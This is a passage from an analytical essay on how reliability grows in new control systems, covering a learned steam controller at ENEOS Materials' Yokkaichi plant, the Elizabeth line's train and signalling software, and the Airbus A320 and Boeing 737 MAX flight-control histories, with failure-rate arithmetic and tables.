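The companies agreed to adopt the controller formally in March 2023, about two years and seven months after the project began. By then it had run for almost a year in total, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. This figure covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, an ENEOS Materials manager said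 the controller had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems.

Yokogawa says that the same model could remain in use after a maintenance shutdown in which the plant was modified. But in its customer account, it says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. If the customer account is right, the trial and the following year tested different versions, which weakens the claim that the model withstood changes to the plant.

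By the clean-record arithmetic, 840 hours without a manual takeover put the 95% upper limit on the takeover rate at one per 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. If the four years, about 35,000 hours, really were free of failures and no revision changed the failure rate, the limit falls to one failure every 16 months. The phrase "model-related problems" also excludes faults in sensors, networks and the connection to the plant. One employee put the controller's reliability at 100%, which plausibly describes daily experience but can't be established from such a record.

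Other projects have also moved in stages.

| Site | Recommendations or first trial | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Recommendations from 2016 | By about November 2017, since Google had nine months of results in August 2018 |
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Project from August 2020, including six months of reviewed recommendations | 35-day trial in January 2022, formal adoption in March 2023 |
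| ENEOS, Kawasaki refinery | Two-day autonomous trial, announced in December 2021 | Continuous operation from January 2023 |
| Evonik, butene distillation | Recommendations from late 2024 | Still in development in November 2026 |

The Kawasaki system is a separate design by the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. It reads 363 sensors and adjusts nine valves at once, according to the company's *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). Even if its two-day trial had no takeovers, that would only rule out a rate above about one every 16 hours, so it is unsurprising that continuous operation took more than a year of further work.

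Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators at Evonik, a German chemical company, still review the AI models' recommendations, and that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced these recommendations.

Aramco and Yokogawa also installed several FKDPP controllers in stages at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia and kept the existing interlocks. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that removes acid gases, and about 5% in power use.

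### Energy savings and reliability

These savings don't measure reliability. A controller can improve its performance by finding a more efficient setting within its limits without becoming less likely to fail. Google's savings rose from 12% to 30%, but the rate of unsafe actions could have fallen, stayed level or risen over the same period.

A fixed limit on a setting protects the plant from the first day, however little the controller has learned. At one test site, BCOOLER could not set a chiller below 40°F or above 52°F. Limits on outcomes are harder to guarantee because the controller has to predict the effects of its actions, so it can become more reliable as its predictions improve. Luo and colleagues found that BCOOLER met these limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. They averaged this rate over the whole trial, so it does not show whether BCOOLER improved.

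Much of the profit from advanced industrial control comes from running a process closer to its limits, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008) explains. A controller that does this well has less room to recover when a sensor fails or the feedstock changes.

Measuring reliability growth would require companies to publish how often the controller proposed an unsafe action, how often the local checks blocked one and how often staff took over. Apart from BCOOLER's results, the public record consists almost entirely of statements by companies that built, sold or bought the systems. No rule like California's disengagement rule applies to these companies. A company that switched off a learned controller after it performed badly would have little reason to announce it, so the published cases probably make success look more common than it is.

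### What a fallback leaves untested

A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Suppose one in 1,000 is unsafe. Without protection, the plant would have about two unsafe actions a week. If the fixed limits and local checks stop all but one in 1,000 of those, an unsafe action gets through about once in ten years.

Without fixed limits and a fallback, the controller would need to become a thousand times more reliable to achieve the same result. Under the power law with β = 0.6, its cumulative exposure would have to grow about 32 million times, which no single plant could manage. The limits and fallback therefore greatly shorten the time to acceptable operation, and with them in place most of the controller's errors only reduce the energy savings.

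The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently of the controller, but both can depend on the same sensor. If the main supply thermometer reads too low, the controller may set the water temperature too high and the local system may accept the setting.

The checks also cover only dangers that someone has written down. The facility managers in Luo and colleagues' trials could easily recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but could not list every one in advance. Some of the limits they wrote were too tight. Widening the limits to save more energy, as Google planned to do, also extends the operating domain.

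A fallback hides how often the learned system would have failed by itself, as human supervision does with cars. In Luo and colleagues' trials, control returned to the rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or could not find an allowed action. Staff at either company could also switch it off. The researchers explain these conditions but report savings rather than how often control returned to the rules. They also excluded the two hours after each change of controller from the energy comparison, so the savings do not measure how smoothly those changes went.

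The fallback needs to keep working too. In the building trials, the rules ran the plant every other day, which tested them regularly. In Yokkaichi, the fallback for the two valves is an operator working by hand. After four years of automatic control, operators have probably had much less practice, and the companies cite the retirement of experienced staff as a reason to automate.

### Why advanced control decays

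Chemical plants have used model predictive control, a conventional form of advanced control, since about 1980. The controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the effects of possible adjustments, then chooses the best ones within set limits. Engineers usually fit the model to data from tests on the plant, so the controller resembles a learned one whose training has stopped, and its history shows what can happen after a successful start.

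An advanced-control system's performance tends to decline slowly at first and then substantially. According to Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020), plants that do not regularly maintain their models turn off about 65% of advanced-control projects in the second and third years. The figure is a rough guide, because it rests on a trade article, a consultancy report and a private communication. The trade article, Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, describes staff disabling controllers or tightening their limits.

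Model predictive controllers can lose performance after deployment. Feedstocks change, equipment wears and managers adopt new operating strategies, so the model gradually stops matching the plant. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey in which 33% of Japanese users called responding to declining performance a major problem. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) proposes new ways to detect the decline, because even well-designed controllers may still lose performance when the process changes unexpectedly.

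How a plant is organised matters as much as the controller's model. *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, by Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira, draws on 11 production lines at seven sites of the Brazilian chemical company Braskem. Some operators lacked training or did not trust the system. Others hesitated to turn a controller back on because they did not know why someone had turned it off. The plants also lost knowledge when staff changed. Saudi Aramco had more than 100 of these controllers, and Forbes and colleagues report that its sites made clearly better use of them where operators had basic training and talked regularly with engineers.

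A controller can also stop doing useful work while it is still switched on. Boder's *Switching off* describes an oil refinery where operators had gradually tightened the limits on nearly every flow, temperature and pressure, until the controllers had no room left to improve anything. The system that optimised the whole unit had been off for a long time. Such a controller may have an excellent safety record and save nothing, so its hours in service can't show whether it still works well.

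Retraining may protect learned controllers from some of this decay. BCOOLER's networks learned from new data every day, so they could adapt to a dirty chiller or a drifting sensor. But each retraining could also introduce a regression, and someone still had to run the tests and repair the data. The Yokkaichi controller is good evidence that a well-maintained learned controller can last, because it has outlasted the second and third years, when many neglected systems go out of use. It is weak evidence about neglected controllers, because it has had unusual attention. Yokogawa promotes it as a world first, and plant staff have continued to refine it.

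A controller's current savings also become difficult to measure after a few years, because the plant has changed since engineers recorded the baseline. ENEOS Materials' 40% figure is relative to manual operation before 2022. The company could update the comparison by returning the valves to manual control for a few scheduled days each year, much as Luo and colleagues alternated their controllers. The plant would use some extra steam on those days, but operators would get practice at taking over.

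## The Elizabeth line: train and signalling software before and after opening

Engineers wrote the train and signalling software for London's Elizabeth line to a specification, without a learned controller. The central section opened in May 2022, three years and five months late, and a year later Transport for London (TfL), which runs the line, still listed train reliability among its main problems. Machine learning can't have caused these delays, which makes the line a useful comparison for robotaxis and industrial controllers. Many of the delays came from combining software from different suppliers, releasing and retesting it, and preparing staff, all of which a learned controller also requires.

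### One train, three signalling systems

The line runs about 73 miles, from Reading and Heathrow Airport in the west to Shenfield and Abbey Wood in the east. Its Class 345 trains share older surface tracks with other services at both ends and use new tunnels in the middle. On most of the surface tracks, drivers follow coloured lights beside the line, and equipment on the train can warn them or apply the brakes. Near Heathrow, the European Train Control System (ETCS) sends instructions to the cab by radio. In the tunnels, software drives the trains under communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains and trackside computers constantly exchange information.

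A train has to switch between these three systems during its journey and also work with the platform doors, radio and power supply. Crossrail Ltd, which built the line, told Britain's public-spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, that no other railway in the world switched between three systems in this way (*Crossrail*, 2021).

Bombardier, now part of Alstom, built the trains under a contract with a TfL subsidiary. Crossrail Ltd managed a separate contract for the trackside signalling, including the software that communicates with the trains. The National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (May 2019) found that this split made the two contracts harder to manage, because each depended heavily on the other.

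The first trains entered service in June 2017, about a month late, on a route with conventional signalling. Trains using ETCS did not carry passengers to Heathrow until July 2020. According to the safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, checks had found 84 points on which ETCS did not meet technical standards. *Crossrail project to Elizabeth line operations* (Smith and Stuckey, 2023) explains that engineers had also given CBTC priority because the tunnels could not open without it. Smith and Stuckey both worked on the operating side of the project, so they know it well but have an interest in presenting it as a success.

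### Where the 41 months went

In early 2018, Crossrail Ltd began testing trains with the new signalling before the software was ready. BBC News' *Crossrail*, citing the 2019 audit, reported that the tests gave few meaningful results because of a software problem. The tests also kept construction crews out of the tunnels. In August 2018, the company announced that the line would not open that December. The main dynamic tests, which use moving trains, began in January 2019, 11 months late and a month after the line should have opened. By March, the company had run 116 tests against a target of 270.

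The audit office broke down the later cost increases by cause but did not do the same for the delay. The delay can be divided roughly by stage using dates from its reports and from Smith and Stuckey. The planned dates below follow from the 11-month slip and the original assumption that trials would take four months.

| Stage | Plan | Outcome | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main dynamic testing | February 2018 | January 2019 | 11 months |
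| Dynamic testing, until the tunnels were ready for trials | 6 months | 26 months | 20 months |
| Trial running and trial operations | 4 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Opening of the central section | December 2018 | May 2022 | 41 months |

Late train and signalling software accounts for much of the first 11 months of the delay, though unfinished tunnels also kept trains out. The middle 20 months are harder to attribute because software work continued while new managers kept finding construction work that earlier reports had missed. The pandemic then stopped construction for nine weeks.

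Crossrail Ltd needed about 200,000 documents to demonstrate that the central section's roughly 500,000 assets, from fire doors to signalling equipment, worked together safely. It had planned to check about a tenth of its contractors' documents, but decided to check them all after finding that many were incomplete.

Crossrail Ltd cut its central teams by about a third in 2018 because it expected to finish that year, and was still refilling crucial posts in 2020. The organisation that would run the tunnels had already hired people for a 2018 opening. Some lost their skills while they waited, and others left before starting the jobs they had trained for.

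Costs are a poor guide to how much of the delay came from software. Between December 2018 and March 2021, the forecast cost of the main construction contracts rose by £1.34 billion. Three stations, Bond Street, Whitechapel and Paddington, accounted for 42% of that, while signalling, communications and control systems accounted for 14%. But Bombardier had a fixed-price contract, so late train software did not add to that contract's direct cost, and even a small signalling contract can delay the whole line.

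The unfinished software would have prevented a December 2018 opening even if the stations had been ready, since the main tests had not begun. By the end of May 2021, finishing the software would not have been enough to open the line, because only three of the ten new stations had been handed over to their operators. The next stage of testing needed six more stations and a software update that was already late. The evidence therefore does not support blaming most of the 41-month delay on either the software or the stations.

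### Trial running and trial operations

Dynamic tests are a poor way to measure reliability because engineers stop and start trains, repeat scenarios and provoke failures on purpose. *Managing Reliability Growth in Practice* (Consterdine, Halliday and colleagues, 2021) describes how Crossrail's engineers therefore also tested several trains together, eventually to a timetable, and recorded whatever went wrong. Control-room staff took part from January 2021, and part of the measured improvement came from their getting better at handling faults rather than from changes to the software.

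During trial running, the next stage, empty trains ran through the tunnels to expose remaining software faults and build up mileage. In trial operations, the last stage before opening, volunteers played passengers while staff practised for incidents such as evacuations. Crossrail's *Trial Running explained* puts the number of scenarios at more than 150.

Planners had expected a mature railway by that stage. Smith and Stuckey recall that real disruptions happened often enough that managers hardly needed to invent any for staff to practise on. It was harder to avoid exhausting new staff and to pass lessons between six or seven shifts. The two stages together took 14 months, apparently counted from 27 March 2021, when the tunnels came under the safety rules of an operating railway. Construction crews closed the line several times during that period, so software faults and staff training do not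 explain all of the extra ten months.

Senior managers met weekly before each stage to judge whether the line was ready. Smith and Stuckey say managers applied clear thresholds with common sense rather than automatically, but give no figures for them. So, as with Waymo's acceptance criteria, readers can't tell how reliable the system had to be on its first day.

The line then opened in steps, each adding traffic, routes or software. Transport for London's *Elizabeth line Operations and Programme Completion Update* (2022) sets out the later releases.

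| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2021 | Trial running begins with 4 trains an hour |
| Summer 2021 | Planned signalling update, 3 to 8 weeks behind schedule by the time of the July audit |
| 24 May 2022 | Central section opens with 12 trains an hour and no Sunday service |
| October 2022 | Update to communications software removes two operating restrictions |
| 6 November 2022 | Trains begin running through from the surface routes into the tunnels |
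| Christmas 2022 | Planned signalling release ELR300, which makes 24 trains an hour possible |
| February 2023 | Planned train software release aimed at reliability |
| Easter 2023 | Planned signalling release ELR400 |
| 21 May 2023 | Full timetable begins, with 24 trains an hour through the centre at peak times |

In July 2021, the audit office expected the summer update to give the signalling its full functions, including the capacity for 24 trains an hour, before trial operations began. TfL's later plan assigned that capacity to ELR300, about a year and a half after the summer update was due. The line could still open without ELR300 because running 12 trains an hour did not require it.

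TfL also kept the first timetable short, from about 6:30 a.m. to 10:30 p.m., to give engineers more time on the tracks (Transport for London, *Elizabeth Line Operational Performance*, 2022). Until 2018 the plan was to open the line all at once. Smith and Stuckey say it later became obvious that this would have cost the most and taken the longest.

### Why reliability grew in steps

Crossrail's engineers tracked reliability with the Duane model, the power law that the robotaxi examples also used. They stated it as a growth slope α, equal to 1 − β, so the average time between failures grows in proportion to

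t^α

where t is cumulative running time. Consterdine and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.4 as the usual range on railways. They had planned for 0.4, but CBTC achieved only 0.20 during testing.

A difference of 0.2 has a large effect. New railway systems often start at 10% to 20% of their target reliability, so many of them need at least a fivefold improvement. The table shows how much cumulative running time has to grow.

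| Growth slope α | To double the time between failures | To increase it fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 times | 3,125 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 214 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 56 times |

At a slope of 0.2, a system that has run for 100 hours would need more than 300,000 hours to improve fivefold, which is more than any test programme could provide before opening.

The measured slope probably made progress look worse than it was. Almost all the failures came from software, and engineers held fixes until they could validate and install them together in one release. The same faults therefore recurred for months, and many were due to disappear at once. To forecast the effect of a release, the engineers assigned each fix an effectiveness, usually 70% to 90% for software. For example, if a release addresses faults that cause 60% of failures and each fix is 80% effective, installing it cuts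 the failure rate by 48% (0.6 × 0.8) and nearly doubles the time between failures.

These percentages come mainly from engineers' judgment, and Consterdine and colleagues accept that some fixes fail and others introduce new faults. They concluded that a smoothed slope between 0.20 and 0.4 was realistic.

Two London Underground projects improved faster. New signalling on the Jubilee line and new trains on the Northern line both showed little or no reliability growth at first, while engineers concentrated on making the equipment work at all, and then reached a slope of about 0.4. Consterdine and colleagues attribute the difference to how much was new. The Underground engineers added a new system to an established railway, whereas Crossrail's trains, tracks and software were all new. A fix to one supplier's software often had to wait for a matching change from another, so one late supplier could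 temporarily stop everyone's improvements.

### Miles between faults

British railways measure fleet reliability in miles per technical incident. TfL counts a fault as an incident if it delays the service by three minutes or more. In 2019, the nine-car trains were averaging about 500 miles between failures, according to *Crossrail* on the transport news site London Reconnections. These trains had a new generation of software, while the seven-car trains already in service used an older version with fewer functions.

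By November 2022, the fleet was consistently running more than 10,000 miles between failures. If the two figures count the same kind of failure, the failure rate fell twentyfold in about three years, halving roughly every eight months. The 2019 figure is second-hand and may include shorter delays, so the improvement could be smaller. TfL described reliability in November 2022 as largely static. Alstom was aiming for about 15,000 miles before the February 2023 software release.

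The three-minute limit matters because many failures were short. Smith and Stuckey report that the complexity of the train's software made it unreliable, but that drivers could recover from most failures fairly quickly by resetting a system. If the driver does this in two minutes, the fault does not count. Some of the measured reliability therefore depends on the drivers' skill, much as a robotaxi's test record depends on its safety driver.

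Punctuality got worse as the service expanded. The next table shows the public performance measure, which is the share of planned trains that finish their journeys on time or nearly on time.

| Period | Service | Share on time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September to 15 October 2022 | Separate central and surface routes | 94.1% overall, 96% in the central section |
| 1 to 29 April 2023 | Through trains | 87.8% overall |
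| 28 May to 24 June 2023 | Through trains and full timetable | 87.5% overall |

The share of late or cancelled trains rose from 5.9% to 12.5%, but this does not mean that the software deteriorated. Transport for London's *EL Programme Assurance Update* (2023) linked some poor days to the added complexity of through trains. In May, its *Operational and Programme Completion Update* (2023) named faulty points on Network Rail's western tracks and the Class 345 trains as the two main problems. In July, its *Elizabeth Line Operations and Programme Completion Update* (2023) still listed train reliability as a key issue, although the fleet had received further software upgrades.

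The Class 345 therefore took more than five years from its first passenger service to reach a steady 10,000 miles between faults, and its reliability had not fully settled after six. That is probably slower than a typical new British fleet, because few others have to integrate three signalling systems. The Jubilee and Northern line figures support this, but they compare rates of growth and do not show how many years either project took.

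### What carries over to learned controllers

Of the Elizabeth line's software problems, integration faults are the most directly relevant to machine-learned control systems. The learned and hand-written parts of a controller can each work well in their own tests but fail when combined, just as trains and signals can. Waymo's school-bus fault was an integration fault, because a change to one part of the software disrupted another.

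Machine-learned control systems also go through a cycle of release and retest, but their fixes may need to go out sooner. Waymo began sending out its school-bus fix within days of approving it, while Crossrail's engineers left known faults in place for months so that they could test several fixes together. Waiting suits a railway, where most faults only cause delays, but it could leave a robotaxi on the road with a dangerous fault unless the operator restricts where the car may drive in the meantime. Crossrail's forecasts also depended on a list of separate faults with a fix for each, which engineers can't draw up for a neural network.

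Staff need time working with any new controller to learn it. Hiring staff early on the Elizabeth line did not replace that experience, and they improved once they were running real trains and handling faults in service. A robotaxi company that trains its remote staff only on simulators should expect similar problems in its first months, including lost skills if the launch is late.

The railway had three advantages over a car on a public road. Its tunnels are closed to other traffic, and screens along the platforms separate passengers from the trains. Its engineers could check the software against written requirements, so they could usually agree on what counted as a fault. And when the software failed, the train could stop while the signalling held back the train behind it. A robotaxi that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash, as one Waymo did near the Golden Gate Bridge. TfL could therefore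 open the line with immature software and improve it in service, although trains ran late as a result.

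## Fly-by-wire airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner has to keep flying when its software fails, whereas a train can usually stop. Regulators therefore certify flight-control software before the aircraft carries passengers. None of the software discussed here learns from data.

Airliners have the longest record of new control technology in safety-critical service. Airlines lost about five Airbus A320s per million flights in the model's first four years and about 0.3 per million over the following 13. Engineers, pilots and airlines all had to learn the aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. Boeing finished rewriting a faulty function less than seven months after the first crash, and American regulators took another 18 months to accept the aircraft.

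### Fly-by-wire and flight-envelope protection

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces. The computers can also apply flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, bank and angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. An A320 pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the largest angle the software allows. Five computers of two different designs control the A320's pitch and roll. If too many computers or sensors fail, the aircraft switches to simpler control rules with fewer protections.

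### Accident rates by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations and averages each one's accident rate over ten years. The flight totals in the table come from the 2017 edition, which covers 1958-2016.

| Generation | New technology | First service | Flights to end of 2016 | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years to |
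|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early autopilots | 1952 | 41 million | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1964 | 254 million | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 1980 | 361 million | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 1988 | 148 million | 0.04 | 2025 |

Airbus stops plotting a generation once it makes fewer than a million flights a year, so the first two averages are decades old. Part of the difference between generations reflects later improvements in airports, training and air traffic control. Accident rates also depend on more than the aircraft's design. The second generation's lowest sustained rate, for example, was about 0.7, but its rate was 1.86 in the ten years to 2016, when few of these jets were still flying.

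Comparing the third and fourth generations over the same years removes much of this problem. The 2015 figures come from Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015*. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

| Ten years to | Generation 3, fatal accidents per million flights | Generation 4, fatal accidents | Generation 4, hull losses |
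|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2016 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 2025 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In 2017 Airbus called the fourth generation's rate stable at about 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights. The rate has since more than halved, so the generation had not reached its long-run rate after 28 years. The latest rate, 0.04, is uncertain because it is based on few accidents. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the generation had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, which implies about 160 million in the last ten years. A rate of 0.04 would mean about six fatal accidents in that period, and a count of six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.01 to 0.08.

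Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. It placed the 737 MAX in the third generation and left out the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Adding both types' crashes to the fourth generation's total would raise it from about six to about nine, but the rate would still be well below the third generation's.

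The best evidence that envelope protection itself helped is that fatal accidents in which pilots lost control in flight are 91% less frequent in the fourth generation than in the third. The fourth generation had none in the ten years to 2025.

### How long the A320 took to improve

Airbus' line for the fourth generation starts in 1997, the A320's tenth year, so it omits the period when a new design is least familiar. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* used to include a chart of accident rates by years since introduction. The chart in the 2005 edition covered accidents to the end of 2004. Boeing dropped it two years later as "misleading", because many other factors had shaped its curves.

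A user on Aviation Stack Exchange described a similar chart from a 2014 study by the insurer Allianz, in which the newest jets had a higher accident rate than the two previous generations for their first year or two. Another user replied that the curves looked bathtub-shaped but were based on small numbers. That caution is sensible, because a single crash in 100,000 flights gives a rate of ten per million.

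The A320's early rate is an estimate based on deliveries. Airbus had delivered about 250 by the end of 1991. If each made about 1,700 flights a year, the fleet had made roughly 600,000 flights when the third one crashed in January 1992. The same assumption gives about 23 million flights from then to the end of 2004. For the final period, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 32 hull losses in the original A320 family, and the hull-loss rate it gives implies about 188 million flights in all.

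| Period | Flights, approximate | Hull losses | Hull losses per million flights (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 to January 1992 | 0.6 million | 3 | 5 (1 to 15) |
| February 1992 to 2004 | 23 million | 6 | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.57) |
| 2005 to 2025 | 164 million | 23 | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) |

Most of the fall came within the first 16 years, probably early in them. The power law's β was about 0.3 between the first two dates and 0.6 between the last two, so improvement slowed as flights accumulated. The last row may understate the improvement, because airlines write off old aircraft after damage they would have repaired on new ones.

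The first row somewhat exaggerates the early danger because it ends on the day of an accident. It also doesn't prove that the A320 was worse than its contemporaries. *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (Weener, 1992) put the worldwide rate at about 1.5 hull losses per million flights. An aircraft type with that rate would have about a 6% chance of three or more hull losses in 600,000 flights. Even with no hull losses in that many flights, the 95% upper limit on the rate would have been five per million.

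### Habsheim, Bangalore and Mont Sainte-Odile

On 26 June 1988 an Air France A320 flew low over an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France, and hit trees beyond the runway. Three of the 136 people on board died. The crew had planned to pass at 100 feet with the nose high, but flew at about 30 feet with the engines at idle and added power too late.

The French commission of inquiry found that the aircraft had worked as designed. Envelope protection kept the wing from stalling, but it could not make the aircraft climb without engine power. The A320 can add thrust automatically when the angle of attack gets too large, but the crew had planned to disable that function for the display, and it does not operate below 100 feet anyway. The captain disputed the findings and blamed slow engine response. The commission also criticised the preparation, because the pilots had not inspected the airfield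 and Air France had approved a lower pass than the rules allowed. Its recommendations concerned people and procedures, and included a ban on carrying passengers during demonstration flights.

An Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. Its automatic thrust was in a descent mode that holds the engines at idle and relies on lowering the nose to maintain speed. The pilots kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path, so the aircraft slowed until it could no longer hold its height.

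India's court of inquiry blamed the pilots for failing to notice the danger and push the thrust levers forward in time. It could not establish how the mode had become active, but thought a pilot had most likely meant to set a descent rate of 700 feet a minute and turned the altitude knob instead. One of the two pilots was still completing supervised flights to qualify as an A320 captain. India grounded its A320s for months. Later versions of the software restore automatic speed control if the aircraft gets too slow in this mode.

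In the third accident, on the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The display used the same window for both modes, showing "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate.

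The difference in height loss was large. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet a minute, so its descent rate on a 3.3-degree path is

14,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet per minute

The A320 was descending four times as fast as intended. Investigators could not determine whether the pilots had forgotten to change modes or had set the wrong value, but they criticised the display and the crew's cross-checking. Airbus changed the display to show the descent rate in four digits.

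The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. France began requiring one only after the crash. Weener reports that crashes into terrain among American operators fell from several a year to none after the United States required these systems in 1975. Early versions gave so many false warnings that pilots often stopped to check them, even though a crew may have only seconds to pull up. He therefore recommended improving the equipment and training crews to respond at once.

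### What pilots and airlines had to learn

All six pilots in these accidents had fewer than 300 hours on the A320, although most had flown thousands of hours on other aircraft. This suggests that inexperience with the A320 contributed to the accidents, but does not prove it, because crews with equally little A320 experience made many flights safely. The Bangalore and Mont Sainte-Odile accidents are stronger evidence, because in both the automation followed a mode that the pilots apparently did not realise they had selected, and experience on older jets would not have taught them the new modes.

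Pilot training changed across the industry while the A320 was maturing. Crew resource management, which trains pilots to share tasks and question one another's decisions, became standard practice in the 1980s. Weener credited the progress up to 1992 to better-organised crews and more realistic simulators, along with better aircraft and airports. At that time, investigators named the flight crew as the primary cause in 70% to 77% of accidents. In Boeing's figures for 1995 to 2004, the share was 56% of hull losses with a known cause. Boeing later stopped publishing primary causes because they oversimplify accidents, so the lower share is only weak evidence that crews improved faster than the rest of the system.

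The A320's record cannot show how much of its improvement came from people and how much from engineering. The Habsheim accident led mainly to new procedures, while the other two also led to changes in the aircraft. Reliability grew partly because pilots learned what the automation would do. Software version numbers don't track that learning, and each airline that adopts the aircraft has to repeat some of it.

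### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017, is an update of a 1960s design and still has mostly conventional controls. Its larger engines sit further forward and higher than on earlier 737s, which makes the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

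MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, paused when the pilots corrected it, and then pushed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds as a familiar trim failure. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the plane's angle-of-attack sensor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

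Between the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim as instructed but couldn't turn the manual trim wheel far enough at high speed. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later said that Ethiopia's final report should have covered the crew's actions more fully, including leaving the engines at high thrust. But the interim measure relied on a startled crew responding correctly under heavy workload, and it had been in place for only four months when the second crash happened.

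### Writing the fix and trusting it

| Date | Event | Months since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash | 0 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash | 4 |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the aircraft, after several other countries | 4½ |
| 16 May 2019 | Boeing announces that the revised MCAS software is complete | 6½ |
| June 2019 | FAA simulator tests expose a further problem in the flight computers | 8 |
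| 29 June to 1 July 2020 | FAA certification flights | 20 |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA accepts the revised aircraft | 25 |

The revised MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. By May 2019 Boeing had flown the new software on 207 test flights.

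Boeing's announcement in May marked the end of one repair, but extra scrutiny then revealed that the aircraft needed another, which took up part of the next 18 months. The June tests showed that a rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser, and that pilots might take too long to recover. Boeing then had to make the aircraft's two flight computers check each other, a bigger change than the original fix. The pandemic also slowed the work.

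Regulators also had to examine how the FAA had approved MCAS. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An international review found in October 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood how MCAS worked, partly because Boeing had given FAA staff fragmented information. The following month, the FAA took back the authority to approve each new 737 MAX individually. The agency also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again, a requirement Boeing had originally worked to avoid.

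Boeing had to satisfy each regulator separately. European regulators approved the aircraft in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, nearly four years after China grounded it. Trade tensions may explain part of China's delay.

The FAA's decision in November 2020 depended on analysis, simulator work and test flights, because flight experience could not yet show how safe the revised 737 MAX was. The aircraft had made about half a million flights before the grounding, so its fatal crash rate was about four per million, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 14. Boeing counts no further hull losses up to the end of 2025, and its published rate implies about 7.4 million flights in all. About 6.9 million of those came after the grounding, which puts the upper limit on the revised aircraft's hull-loss rate at 0.43 per million, still three times the third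 generation's average rate of fatal accidents. Showing that the revised aircraft matches that average would take about 21 million flights.

Doubts about Boeing remained despite confidence in the software. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died and MCAS was not involved, but the FAA limited production while it examined Boeing's quality controls.

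### How far the comparison holds

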